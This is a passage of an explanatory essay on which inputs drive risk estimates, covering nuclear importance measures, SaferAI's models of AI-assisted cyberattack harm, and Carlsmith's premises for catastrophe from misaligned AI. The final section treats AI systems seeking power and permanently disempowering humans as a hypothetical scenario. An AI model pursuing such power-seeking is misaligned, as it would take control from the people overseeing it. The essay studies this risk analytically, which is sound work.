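Nuclear analysts have a lot of data on failures. US reactors had accumulated more than 2,700 reactor-years of operation when NEI wrote its guideline, and almost 4,000 by the end of 2025, according to Balch's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026). Idaho National Laboratory's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* documents the NRC's database of common-cause failures. These data are much better for estimating how often pumps and valves fail than for checking the estimated core damage frequency. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, 4,000 reactor-years would produce only 0.04 core damage accidents on average.

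The models must also meet shared standards. In 1991 the NRC's advisory committee complained that the agency's staff used risk assessment inconsistently, as an NRC working group recounted in *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1994). By the time of Regulatory Guide 1.201, an owner who wanted to reclassify equipment needed a peer-reviewed model of equipment failures at full power. Standards for models of fires, earthquakes and shutdown came later, so owners at first had to justify those models case by case.

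Finally, every plant uses the same two outputs, so a score of 0.005 is always a share of the same kind of risk. The advisory committee still had doubts about the cut-offs, which the next section discusses.

Estimates of harm from AI-assisted attacks lack all three conditions. Many of their inputs come from expert judgment, and attackers, unlike valves, adapt to defences, so old data can quickly become misleading. There is no established equivalent of the nuclear peer-review standards. There is also no agreed output, and an input's share can change greatly when the output is measured in log dollars instead of dollars, as example one showed. A cut-off of 0.005 would therefore have little meaning in such a model.

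Analysts in other fields could more easily copy the safeguards around the cut-offs. They could keep the stricter treatment unless someone documents a case for relaxing it, make it easier for reviewers to raise a ranking than to lower one, and test what happens if everything they dismissed as minor gets worse at once.

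## How component rankings mislead

A component can score below a cut-off for reasons that have little to do with its effect on safety. The NRC listed most of these reasons in 1998, in an appendix to its general guide on risk-informed changes. The current edition, *RG 1.174*, repeats the list almost word for word.

### Masking

Suppose an analyst adds an unrelated cause of harm, D, to example two. There is little data on D, so the analyst plays safe and enters a pessimistic probability of 5%. The probability of harm rises from 0.6% to 5.6%, and the scores change as follows:

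| | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.050 → 0.047 | 0.83 → 0.09 | 8.5 → 1.8 |
| B | 0.100 → 0.095 | 0.83 → 0.09 | 16.8 → 2.6 |
| C | 0.995 → 0.945 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 167 → 18 |

A has not changed, and its failure still makes harm almost 5 percentage points more likely. But Fussell–Vesely importance and RAW both divide by the total risk, which is now nine times as large, so A drops below a RAW cut-off of 2. Engineers call this masking. Masking leaves A, B and C in the same order, so it mainly matters when someone applies a fixed cut-off.

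If D's true probability is 0.5%, A's RAW should be 5.1. Overestimating D's probability is therefore cautious when judging the total risk, but not when deciding which equipment needs less attention. Plant models are unevenly pessimistic because, as the NRC explains, analysts screen hazards in stages, study the larger contributors in detail and leave more conservative estimates for the rest.

A ranking may mislead when one cause dominates the total but has a rougher estimate than the others. NEI gives the example of flooding inside the plant. It recommends calculating the scores with and without the dominant cause, and treating a component as a candidate for the significant group if its score exceeds a cut-off in either calculation. This works for D. It would fail if D were five unrelated causes with probabilities of 1% each, because removing any one of them would still leave A's RAW just below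 2. Birnbaum importance is a more general check, since D hardly affects it.

Optimistic assumptions can also make equipment look less important than it is. Suppose the model assumes that operators prevent harm in 90% of the cases where A and B both fail. Without D, A's Fussell–Vesely importance falls from 0.83 to 0.33, and C's rises from 0.17 to 0.67. Those values are correct if operators are that successful, but estimates of their success are partly subjective. Analysts also sometimes model such rescues only for the leading accident scenarios, which lowers the scores only of the equipment in those scenarios. The NRC suggests removing all the rescues from the model and checking which components change category.

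### One component, several basic events

A fault tree may contain several basic events for one component. Suppose the 10% for safeguard A consists of failures to start (4%), failures while running (3%) and time under repair (3%), which never overlap. The Fussell–Vesely scores of the three events are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.25, but each has a RAW of 8.5 because any of them disables A. Splitting a component into several events therefore divides its Fussell–Vesely importance among them but doesn't divide its RAW. For this reason, NEI's procedure adds up the Fussell–Vesely scores but takes the highest RAW.

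The arithmetic is easy, but someone who knows the model has to find all the events that involve a component, and some are listed under other names. A component may be part of an operator action, or its failure may start an accident as well as weaken the response to one. Some software leaves a component's role in starting accidents out of its importance scores. In that case, NEI has analysts ask whether the component could directly cause a serious initiating event, such as the loss of all feedwater, whose own Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.005.

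### Common-cause failures

RAW assumes that a component has failed, but the effect on similar components depends on why it failed. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways for software to handle this. For example, suppose two identical pumps each fail about 1% of the time, and either one is enough to prevent harm. A tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables both.

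| Assumption about the failed pump | Chance that the other has failed too | RAW |
|---|---|---|
| The cause affects only this pump | 1% | 9 |
| The cause is unknown | 11% | 100 |
| The cause affects both pumps | 100% | 925 |

The same pump can therefore have a RAW of 9 or 925, depending on a software setting. The first assumption suits a pump out for planned maintenance, and the second suits an unexplained breakdown. The third exaggerates the importance of a single pump but is right for estimating the effect of losing the whole system. So Bäckström and colleagues let users choose a setting for each type of group. Their risk-monitoring software also lets operators record a successful test of the other pump, which rules out a shared cause and lowers the calculated risk.

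The shortcut of setting the failed component's probability to 1 leaves every other probability unchanged. Borgonovo and Smith point out in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* that this is correct only if failures are independent. A reader can check for this problem by asking whether the software assumed independence, and can distrust any RAW for a backup component if nobody knows.

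None of this helps if the model has no common-cause event. NEI tells analysts to consider adding one where it is missing. But models normally include shared causes only within a system. Modelers assume that differences in design and environment make causes that span several systems negligible, and the importance scores can't be used to test that assumption.

### Cut sets that the software drops

A large fault tree has so many minimal cut sets that the software discards the rarest ones, a step called truncation. For a plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, NEI recommends discarding only those below 1 in 10 billion per year.

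Even that limit can hide an important component. Suppose a part fails one time in a million and appears in only one cut set, which has a frequency of 1 in 20 billion per year, so the software drops it. If the part did fail, the remaining failures in that cut set would occur once in 20,000 years, which is five times the plant's total core damage frequency. The part's true RAW is 6, but because no remaining cut set contains the part, the software reports a RAW of 1 or no value at all.

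The NRC expects the remaining cut sets to capture at least 95% of core damage frequency. The dropped cut set in this example accounts for only 0.0005%, so a model could meet that standard and still miss the part. Fussell–Vesely importance is much less affected by the omission, because a cut set that contributes so little to the risk adds almost nothing to the score.

This error is most likely to affect very reliable components with no backup, or only a weak one. At NEI's truncation limit, any component with a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 could have a RAW above 2 and still have all its cut sets dropped. To remove the error, an analyst can find the components that are in the fault tree but not in the results, assume one at a time that each has failed, and solve the whole model again instead of reusing the stored cut sets. This requires an extra run for each component.

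### Certain failure and realistic changes

Cutting back on testing might double or triple a component's failure probability, but would be unlikely to raise it to 100%, the value used to calculate RAW. In the second example, C's RAW is about 20 times A's, yet tripling C's failure probability raises the risk by 33%, while tripling A's raises it by 167%. For proportional changes like these, Fussell–Vesely importance ranks the components correctly and RAW ranks them in the wrong order.

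RAW also can't distinguish between components whose failure alone causes the top event. As Borgonovo and Smith note, all of them have the same RAW, which is 1 divided by the present risk. In the Finnish pipeline example from an earlier section, the pipe, valve and pump all had a RAW of 99 before the engineers added backups, even though the pump failed 1,000 times as often as the pipe.

RAW is the right measure for equipment that someone plans to take out of service. It is also useful as a warning about components whose failure probability might be badly wrong. For other changes, it is best to recalculate the risk with the expected change. But people may not know how much a change in testing or paperwork affects reliability, which is why regulators turned to importance measures.

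The scores are uncertain. Borgonovo and Smith calculated the range of each event's RAW in a model of NASA lunar missions, and the ranges overlapped too much to separate important events from unimportant ones with certainty.

### Groups

Suppose four valves must all fail to cause an accident, each fails 1% of the time, and this combination of failures accounts for 0.4% of a plant's risk. Each valve has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.004 and a RAW of 1.4, so all four fall below the nuclear cut-offs. If the owner cuts back on maintenance and one valve's failure probability triples, the risk rises by 0.8%. If all four probabilities triple, the combination becomes 81 times as likely and the risk rises by 32%, ten times the sum of the four separate effects.

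Component rankings may mislead when similar or redundant components all rank low and would all get the same new treatment. One remedy is to score the whole group, but the NRC says there is no widely accepted definition of such a score, and shared equipment makes it hard to construct. For example, if two pumps each have their own power supply, both pumps stop when the first power supply fails and the second pump breaks down. A score for the power system that considers only the loss of both supplies would miss this case.

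NEI's final test, which raises the failure probabilities of all the low-ranked equipment together, deals with the problem more directly. It would catch the four valves, but the result depends heavily on the multiplier. With a multiplier of five, the top of NEI's range, risk increases by 250% instead of 32%. The test's value therefore depends on the quality of the evidence about how much failure rates might rise. If the same neglect could disable several valves at once, the analyst should raise the common-cause probabilities as well.

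### Rankings that change when someone acts on them

Engineers use rankings to decide what to improve, and the improvements then change the rankings. After adding the second valve and pump in Laitonen and Niemelä's 2014 pipeline example, the engineers make the pipe ten times more reliable. Making the new pump ten times more reliable as well cuts the system's failure probability from 12 in a million to 3 in a million.

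Suppose a component counts as high-risk if its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.1 and its RAW is above 1,000, as medium-risk if it meets one condition and as low-risk if it meets neither. The last step then has this effect:

| | Fussell–Vesely | RAW | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pump | 0.83 → 0.33 | 834 → 3,345 | Medium → high |
| New valve | 0.08 → 0.33 | 835 → 3,345 | Low → high |

The system is four times safer, but the pump has moved up one category because the engineers improved it, and the valve has moved up two although nobody changed it.

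Laitonen and Niemelä prefer a chart that plots Birnbaum importance against failure probability. On this chart, the new valve stays where it was, and the new pump moves only toward greater reliability. The original pump and valve also move, because each now has a more reliable backup. Multiplying a component's two values gives its absolute contribution to the risk, which for the new valve is 1 in a million both before and after the change.

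The chart's category boundaries can therefore be fixed lines of equal risk. To draw them, someone has to decide how much absolute risk one component may contribute, a decision people can avoid by using relative cut-offs.

### Equipment and hazards that the model leaves out

Suppose that in example two there is also a 1% chance of a flood, which causes harm unless a barrier, E, holds. E fails 10% of the time. In a model that includes floods, E has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.14 and a RAW of 2.3, both above the nuclear cut-offs. In a model without floods, E has no score, and a reader could easily mistake the missing score for a low one.

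Analysts sometimes leave equipment out of a risk model because it is very reliable. NEI notes that this is valid only while the equipment stays reliable. If an earthquake model omits a tank because it is strong enough to survive, the owner has to keep it that strong, whatever category it is assigned. The NRC therefore treats everything analysts considered when building the model as potentially significant, including parts they later screened out or truncated.

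Sensitivity runs and group measures only vary what is already in the model, so they don't help with what it leaves out. Comparing the model with a full equipment list can reveal missing components, and extra analysis can cover some missing hazards. No established method exists for other gaps, and the NRC gives the influence of a plant's organisation as an example. It suggests that owners can sometimes design a change to avoid a gap. If the model doesn't cover shutdown, for instance, the owner can limit the change to equipment that plays no part in shutdown.

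### The debate over categories

Nuclear analysts argued about these problems while the NRC was preparing to let plant owners reclassify equipment. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, discussed two main limitations. The scores of single components have no simple relationship to the scores of groups, so some common measures don't realistically show how the total risk responds to changes. The measures also usually ignore uncertainty about the inputs, so the conclusions may not be robust.

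Vesely replied in the same journal with "supplemental viewpoints", and the three answered in a one-page *Response to ‘Supplemental viewpoints on the use of importance measures’* (1998). Laitonen and Niemelä report that the exchange included the claim that Fussell–Vesely importance and RAW have no direct relationship, and they disagree, citing the formula that links the two scores. The claim is true only in the weaker sense that two components with the same Fussell–Vesely importance can have very different RAWs if one fails much more often than the other.

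Vesely (1998), in *Reservations on "ASME Risk-Based Inservice Inspection and Testing"*, objected to an engineering society's use of Fussell–Vesely importance to categorise components. He warned that it could miss important contributors and lead to unsafe conclusions, and wanted engineers to combine importance measures with existing safety principles. Example two supports his warning. If C failed only once in 100,000 times, its Fussell–Vesely importance would be 0.002, below the nuclear cut-off, although its failure would still make harm certain.

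In February 2000 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the NRC that it preferred to judge decisions by their effect on core damage and large early releases, but accepted that nobody could easily calculate this effect for special treatment requirements. It called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and said the relationship between the cut-offs and actual risk was unknown. Different applications also used different cut-offs. One rule put a component in the high category if its Fussell–Vesely importance exceeded 0.005 and its RAW exceeded 2, or if either score was very high (above 0.1 for Fussell–Vesely or 100 for RAW). With the pessimistic cause D in the model, A would miss the high category under this rule but qualify under NEI's later one, which requires a component to exceed only one of the two lower cut-offs.

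Some owners had stopped using importance measures for this purpose and instead used Top Event Prevention Analysis, which looks for sets of equipment that are enough to prevent the accident. In example two, harm can't occur if C works and either A or B works, so an owner could protect C and A, or C and B. This avoids the problem with groups, because the analyst chooses a whole set at once. *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases* (Youngblood, 1998) compares the method with importance measures on a simple example. The committee agreed the approach might be good for defence in depth. But the sets come from the same fault tree, so the method can't find a hazard that the tree omits.

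The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards cared most about whether the expert panel's final categories were robust. It wanted panels to know the limitations of their chosen method and to see sensitivity analyses, results from alternative methods and the effect of those results on the two risk measures. That is sensible, but a panel can't correct every kind of error. Plant staff may notice that a barrier they rely on is missing from the model. They are unlikely to notice a truncated cut set or the wrong common-cause setting, because neither is visible in a list of scores. Analysts therefore have to fix those problems before the panel meets.

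## What drives estimates of harm from AI misuse

Cyberattacks are one of the few kinds of AI misuse for which analysts have built full numerical models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), part of a project led by the organisation SaferAI, presents nine such models. They cover attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, including data theft, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure. The team then asked which factors account for the harm that AI adds, and which account for the uncertainty.

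### Four factors and two benchmarks

Each model multiplies the same four factors as example one. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the figures without AI are 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $800,000 of damage per successful attack, which multiply to roughly $102 million a year. The four figures come from incident reports, surveys and expert review, and mostly describe the period before attackers made much use of AI.

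Uplift, the increase due to AI, is harder to estimate because nobody has measured, for example, how an AI system's abilities change the number of attackers. The team used two benchmarks to represent those abilities. Cybench contains 40 security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws. Experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical AI system could solve and estimated the value of each factor given a system that capable. The "state of the art" setting represents the best systems of October 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The "saturated" setting represents a system that can solve the hardest tasks the experts considered. Both settings assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI.

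The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, which required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. For the other eight models, the team used simulated experts. One AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered in five roles, such as malware engineer or intelligence analyst, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

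### Dividing the uplift among the factors

In their first sensitivity analysis, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the change in the logarithm of harm among the factors. Each factor adds the same amount to this change regardless of the order in which the factors change, so its Shapley value is the logarithm of the ratio of its mean with AI to its mean without AI.

Suppose AI multiplies the number of actors by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 2.0 and damage by 1.1. Harm then rises by a factor of 3.96, and the attribution is:

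| Factor | Ratio | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1.5 | 0.405 | 29% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.2 | 0.182 | 13% |
| Chance of success | 2.0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Damage per success | 1.1 | 0.095 | 7% |

Dividing the change in dollars instead would give almost the same shares (30%, 14%, 49% and 7%), so the choice of scale matters little here.

The shares don't measure the size of the uplift. Ratios of 1.04, 1.02, 1.07 and 1.01 give nearly the same percentages, even though harm rises by only 15%. Because a factor can also fall, the team divides by the sum of the absolute values. If damage halved in the example, the shares would be 21%, 9%, 35% and −35%. Harm would still rise by 80%, but the 35% for the chance of success would no longer be a share of that rise.

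In the published results, estimated harm with state-of-the-art AI is higher than the baseline in seven of the nine models, with the largest proportional rise in phishing. No single factor is the largest driver across all the models, and a factor that is crucial in one can have a negligible or negative effect in another. The number of attempts per actor is never the largest driver, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure.

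### Dividing the uncertainty

The second analysis uses delta indices, which measure how much learning a factor's value changes the whole distribution of harm. Murray and colleagues found that learning the value of any one factor leaves much of the uncertainty, and concluded that all four factors contribute similarly.

The finding doesn't fully support the conclusion. In example one, damage explains 77% of the variance of log harm but has a delta of only 0.48, so one factor can dominate even when its delta is moderate. The simulation also draws all the factors from one expert at a time, which keeps an expert's high or low estimates together. This is sensible for estimating the total, but it means that the value of one factor also gives information about which expert was drawn, and so about the other factors. Deltas calculated this way will tend to be more similar than the factors' separate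 contributions.

The published ranges for small-company ransomware allow a rough check. If the factors were independent and lognormal, each one's share of the variance of log harm would be proportional to the square of the logarithm of its 95th percentile divided by its 5th. Using the simulated experts' estimates, and recovery costs as the damage, the shares are:

| Factor | 5th to 95th percentile, state of the art | Share, state of the art | Share, saturated |
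|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 3.7 to 58 | 27% | 31% |
| Attempts per actor | 71 to 588 | 16% | 26% |
| Chance of success | 0.44% to 15% | 45% | 33% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million to $1.84 million | 13% | 10% |

These ranges imply that the 95th percentile of harm at the state of the art should be about 200 times the 5th. The team's simulation gave about 225, so the approximation is reasonable. No factor dominates the uncertainty, but the chance of success contributes over three times as much as damage in both settings. A researcher could therefore narrow this estimate more by studying how often attacks succeed than by studying how much damage they do.

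### Human and simulated experts

The ransomware model is the only one with estimates from both human and simulated experts. The two groups agreed well on probabilities, with an average gap of 6% and none above 15%. For quantities, such as the number of actors, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower than the human experts' and varied less from one another. Human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm than simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

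A gap of this size can change the sign of a factor's contribution. If humans expect AI to raise the number of groups from 10 to 30, an estimate 70% lower is 9. This is below the original 10, so the largest contribution becomes negative.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) reran the ransomware study with two other AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also co-wrote the SaferAI report.) The simulated panels again matched the humans closely on probabilities but not on counts. The table shows the median estimates for an AI system that can solve the hardest tasks. The shares in the last three rows assume, for illustration, that every panel also expected the chance of success to double and damage to stay the same.

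| | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per actor | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts, as a multiple of the baseline | 1 | 6 | 4 | 79 |
| Share of uplift: actors | | 44% | 47% | 57% |
| Share of uplift: attempts | | 28% | 21% | 30% |
| Share of uplift: chance of success | | 28% | 33% | 14% |

Actors rank first in every column, which is mildly reassuring. But the chance of success ranks above attempts for one AI model and well below them for the other, even though the assumption about success is the same for both. The panels' written reasons don't explain the difference, since both panels listed the same obstacles to new attackers, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but chose very different multipliers.

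Giving one AI model several roles does little to reveal this kind of disagreement. In the first round, two roles on the same AI model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same role on different AI models differed by 4.8. After the panels had seen a summary of their answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between AI models shrank only to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz therefore regard disagreement between AI models as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel. SaferAI's five simulated experts all ran on one AI model, so their narrow spread is weak evidence that the estimates are precise.

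### Negative contributions

In four of the nine models (data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial of service and espionage), at least one factor has a negative contribution. In the espionage model at the state of the art, all four factors do. Some of these negative contributions could be real, since the simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

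Murray and colleagues also point to the simulated experts' tendency to replace the baseline ranges, which are often wide and skewed, with narrower, more symmetric ones. Suppose the baseline for some factor is lognormal with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, which gives a mean of 16.5. A simulated expert raises the median to 12 but narrows the standard deviation to 0.3, which gives a mean of only 12.6. Because the attribution uses means, the factor shows a 24% fall even though the expert thought AI would raise it by 20%.

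An analyst can check for this by repeating the attribution with medians. A better approach is to have the same experts estimate the baseline too, so that a habit of stating narrow ranges affects both halves of the ratio.

Ambiguous questions can have a similar effect. The worksheet for the ransomware study listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. In the rerun by Lorenz and Fritz, four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied these and started from $165,000, while the humans started from $550,000. The GPT-5.1 panel expected AI to raise payments slightly, and its first estimate for the weakest AI system had a median of $180,000. Compared with a baseline of $550,000, that looks like a fall of two thirds. Rewording the question removed the discrepancy. SaferAI's own simulated experts seem to have read the question as intended, because their estimates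 centre on about $630,000.

### What the models hold fixed

None of the nine models includes a response by defenders. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. But AI that finds flaws for attackers can also help defenders fix them, and the defenders' response could affect some factors more than others. Faster patching would mainly lower the chance that an attack succeeds, while better backups would mainly lower the damage. Leaving defence out can therefore change the ranking of the factors as well as the total harm estimate.

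The models also treat the factors as separate causes, although Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success might attract more actors. If it does, some of the uplift credited to the number of actors is really due to the higher chance of success.

The choice of benchmark may also matter, because each estimate depends on only one, and the human experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. In the ransomware model, the estimates of the numbers of actors and attempts depend on BountyBench, while the estimate of damage depends on Cybench. The team concedes that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. A small estimated uplift in damage could therefore mean that AI hardly affects damage, or that the experts had no relevant evidence about it.

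### Is there really no dominant driver?

AI may well help different attackers in different ways. The simulated experts argued plausibly, for example, that current AI can already write convincing phishing emails but can't yet help much with sophisticated attacks on large infrastructure. But noisy estimates would also make it look as if no single factor dominates. If one factor truly led by a modest margin in all nine scenarios, random errors would still put other factors first in some of them. Since most of the estimates come from one AI model whose numerical estimates differ from humans', the lack of a dominant factor is better evidence about how the estimates were elicited than about the actual risks. This lack is a good reason not to concentrate on a single factor yet, but it doesn't show that the factors matter equally.

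Random error wouldn't keep attempts per actor out of first place nine times, but a bias shared by all the simulated experts could. The human experts' median estimates support the finding for one scenario, in which attempts per actor doubled and the number of actors tripled. Even there, the experts disagreed about the reasons. Some expected AI to automate the most time-consuming work, while others doubted that criminals would risk the attention that more attacks bring.

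Rerunning all nine risk models with several AI models would be cheap. Lorenz and Fritz spent about $11 on the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. If the same factor ranked first in a scenario whichever AI model produced the estimates, it would be a more credible driver, although AI models trained on similar text may share some errors. Human panels for two or three more scenarios would help catch those errors. Eventually, analysts will also be able to test the risk models against real losses. Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses hardly change, analysts will know that the model needs revising.

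### Other models of misuse

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public access to an AI system as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to global cyber harm. In this estimate, 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill, high-volume attacks such as phishing, whereas the SaferAI models have no clear leading contributor. But the team chose the figures for each type of attack to add up to an outside estimate of total losses, and describes the dominance of low-skill attacks as a modelling choice, not an independent finding.

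That outside estimate affects the total added harm more than the team's assumption about defence does. The estimate is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added harm is proportional to it. Across that interval, the added harm ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion. By comparison, if defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall from $68 billion to $31 billion.

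Access has the largest effect on the estimate. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective exposure to the system to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Access is also one of the least well supported inputs, because the team guessed how well different restrictions work and cited no source.

The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm is much more robust. Even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from low-skill attacks and the baseline were at the bottom of its interval, about $3.7 billion would remain. But this calculation holds the other guesses fixed, and the team reports single values without simulating their combined uncertainty.

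For biological misuse, Anterola and colleagues also model harm as a product of factors, but they give no values for how often attacks would occur or how much harm they would do, because they consider the evidence too limited. Their biological model therefore produces no total estimate of harm and no ranking of the inputs that drive it.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters directly estimated the total annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI systems reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, adds that the forecasts were for 2028 and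 that participants also considered scenarios with safeguards.

The fivefold rise resembles the result of a one-at-a-time test, except that a whole group of inputs changes together. It suggests that the experts consider AI capabilities important, but it doesn't show how much of the rise comes from more attempts, a higher chance of success or greater harm. It also doesn't compare uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about other inputs, such as how many people would want to cause an epidemic. A forecaster could start to address both limitations by asking the same experts to estimate each factor separately and checking whether the product matches the total they gave.

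## What drives estimates of catastrophe from misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users didn't intend. Nobody has data on how often this leads to catastrophe, so estimates of the risk come from models whose inputs are mostly judgments. The simplest models multiply a chain of probabilities, and others use fault trees. Both depend on forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, which come from separate models.

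### Six premises

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, split the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. They concern AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their strategic position. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters |
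|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: such systems become feasible | 65% | 25% to 90% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
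| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.00002% to 44% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The nine reviewers are those who gave Open Philanthropy a number for every premise. The last column comes from 21 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, who reviewed the argument in 2023.

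The method used for log harm in example one also works here. A calculation from the reviewers' answers, treating the premises as independent, gives these shares of the variance of the log product:

| Premise | All nine | Without the lowest reviewer | Without one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 2% | 15% | 20% |
| Incentives | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 56% | 22% | 32% |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 36% | 9% |
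| Disempowerment | 32% | 21% | 29% |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 6% |

Alignment difficulty ranks first, but mainly because one reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, gave it a probability of 0.1%. Without his answers, high-impact failures rank first, largely because an anonymous reviewer gave them a probability of 10%. Without either reviewer, alignment difficulty ranks first again. With so few reviewers, one can determine which premise ranks first. A safer conclusion is that alignment difficulty and disempowerment together account for at least 40% of the variance in every column, while incentives and catastrophe account for little.

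Reviewers who doubt one premise tend to doubt others, so the variance of their log products is more than twice the sum of the variances for the separate premises, whether or not Thorstad is included. General optimism or pessimism about AI therefore acts as a seventh input that isn't on the list of premises.

The superforecasters' figures point to disempowerment more clearly. The product of their probabilities is about 25 times lower than Carlsmith's. Their higher probabilities for the first three premises double the product, but their lower probabilities for the other three divide it by 8 for disempowerment, 2.6 for high-impact failures and 2.4 for catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the catastrophe premise as largely a question of ethics, so better forecasting may not settle that part of the disagreement.

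### Does splitting up the risk make it look smaller?

When asked for an overall probability, the superforecasters gave 1%, five times the product of their medians. One reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave 65%, although his six answers multiply to 44%. Part of the superforecasters' gap may arise because the product of a group's medians needn't equal the median of its members' products, but that can't explain Kokotajlo's gap.

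Critics such as the AI safety researcher Nate Soares blame low estimates on the long chain of premises. When people judge a later premise, they may not fully assume that the earlier ones are true, and they may avoid probabilities near 100%. If someone believes the answer to each of six questions is 95% but says 85%, the product falls from 74% to 38%. Soares put the overall risk above 77% and merged several of the premises.

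A single premise can also cover very different situations. Participants in a 2023 workshop noted that even if alignment is hard, some developers could succeed at it, and their aligned systems could help contain the misaligned ones. A probability of disempowerment has to average over worlds with and without such aligned systems. If the disempowerment premise accounts for a high share of the variance, a researcher can't tell from that share which of these worlds to study.

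### Does uncertainty make the world safer?

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for their own versions of Carlsmith's probabilities. The questions concerned an out-of-control AI at any date, not just before 2070. Froolow then simulated the risk in three steps:

1. For each premise, pick a respondent at random and use that person's answer.
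2. Multiply the answers together.
3. Repeat 5,000 times.

About half of the products were below 3%, while around 5% of them were above 50%. Froolow's preferred average, the geometric mean of the odds, was 1.6%, compared with 18.7% for a calculation that ignored the uncertainty. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world. One very low answer makes a product tiny, and high answers can't offset it because a probability can't exceed 100%.

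In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) reproduced the effect in an interactive model built with the software Analytica. The team replaced each of Carlsmith's six figures with a distribution. As they widened the distributions, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed.

A simpler case shows why. Suppose each of six premises has a probability of either 30% or 90%, and the two are equally likely. The average for each premise is 60%, and 0.6 multiplied by itself six times is 4.7%. Across all the combinations, the median product is only 2.0%, but the mean is still 4.7%. In general, for two uncertain quantities,

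E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

so if they are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, however uncertain each one is.

Decisions about expected harm depend on the mean. Someone who thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads 30% or 90% of the time should bet on the next toss as if the probability were 60%. So the fall in the median is no reason to worry less about AI. Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on why we see no alien civilisations. The probability that none exist depends on the lower end of a distribution, which uncertainty does change.

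Turning the model round also reverses the effect on the median. Suppose humanity survives only if six things all go right, each with a probability of 30% or 90%. The mean risk is now 95.3%, and uncertainty raises the median risk to 98.0%. Soares argues for a structure of this kind, in which catastrophe is the default and several things must go right to avoid it. Others reply that humanity has survived earlier dangers without meeting any fixed list of conditions. While the choice between the two structures remains unsettled, it is one of the drivers of the estimate, and the MTAIR team recommends treating it as uncertain too.

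### Keeping each person's answers together

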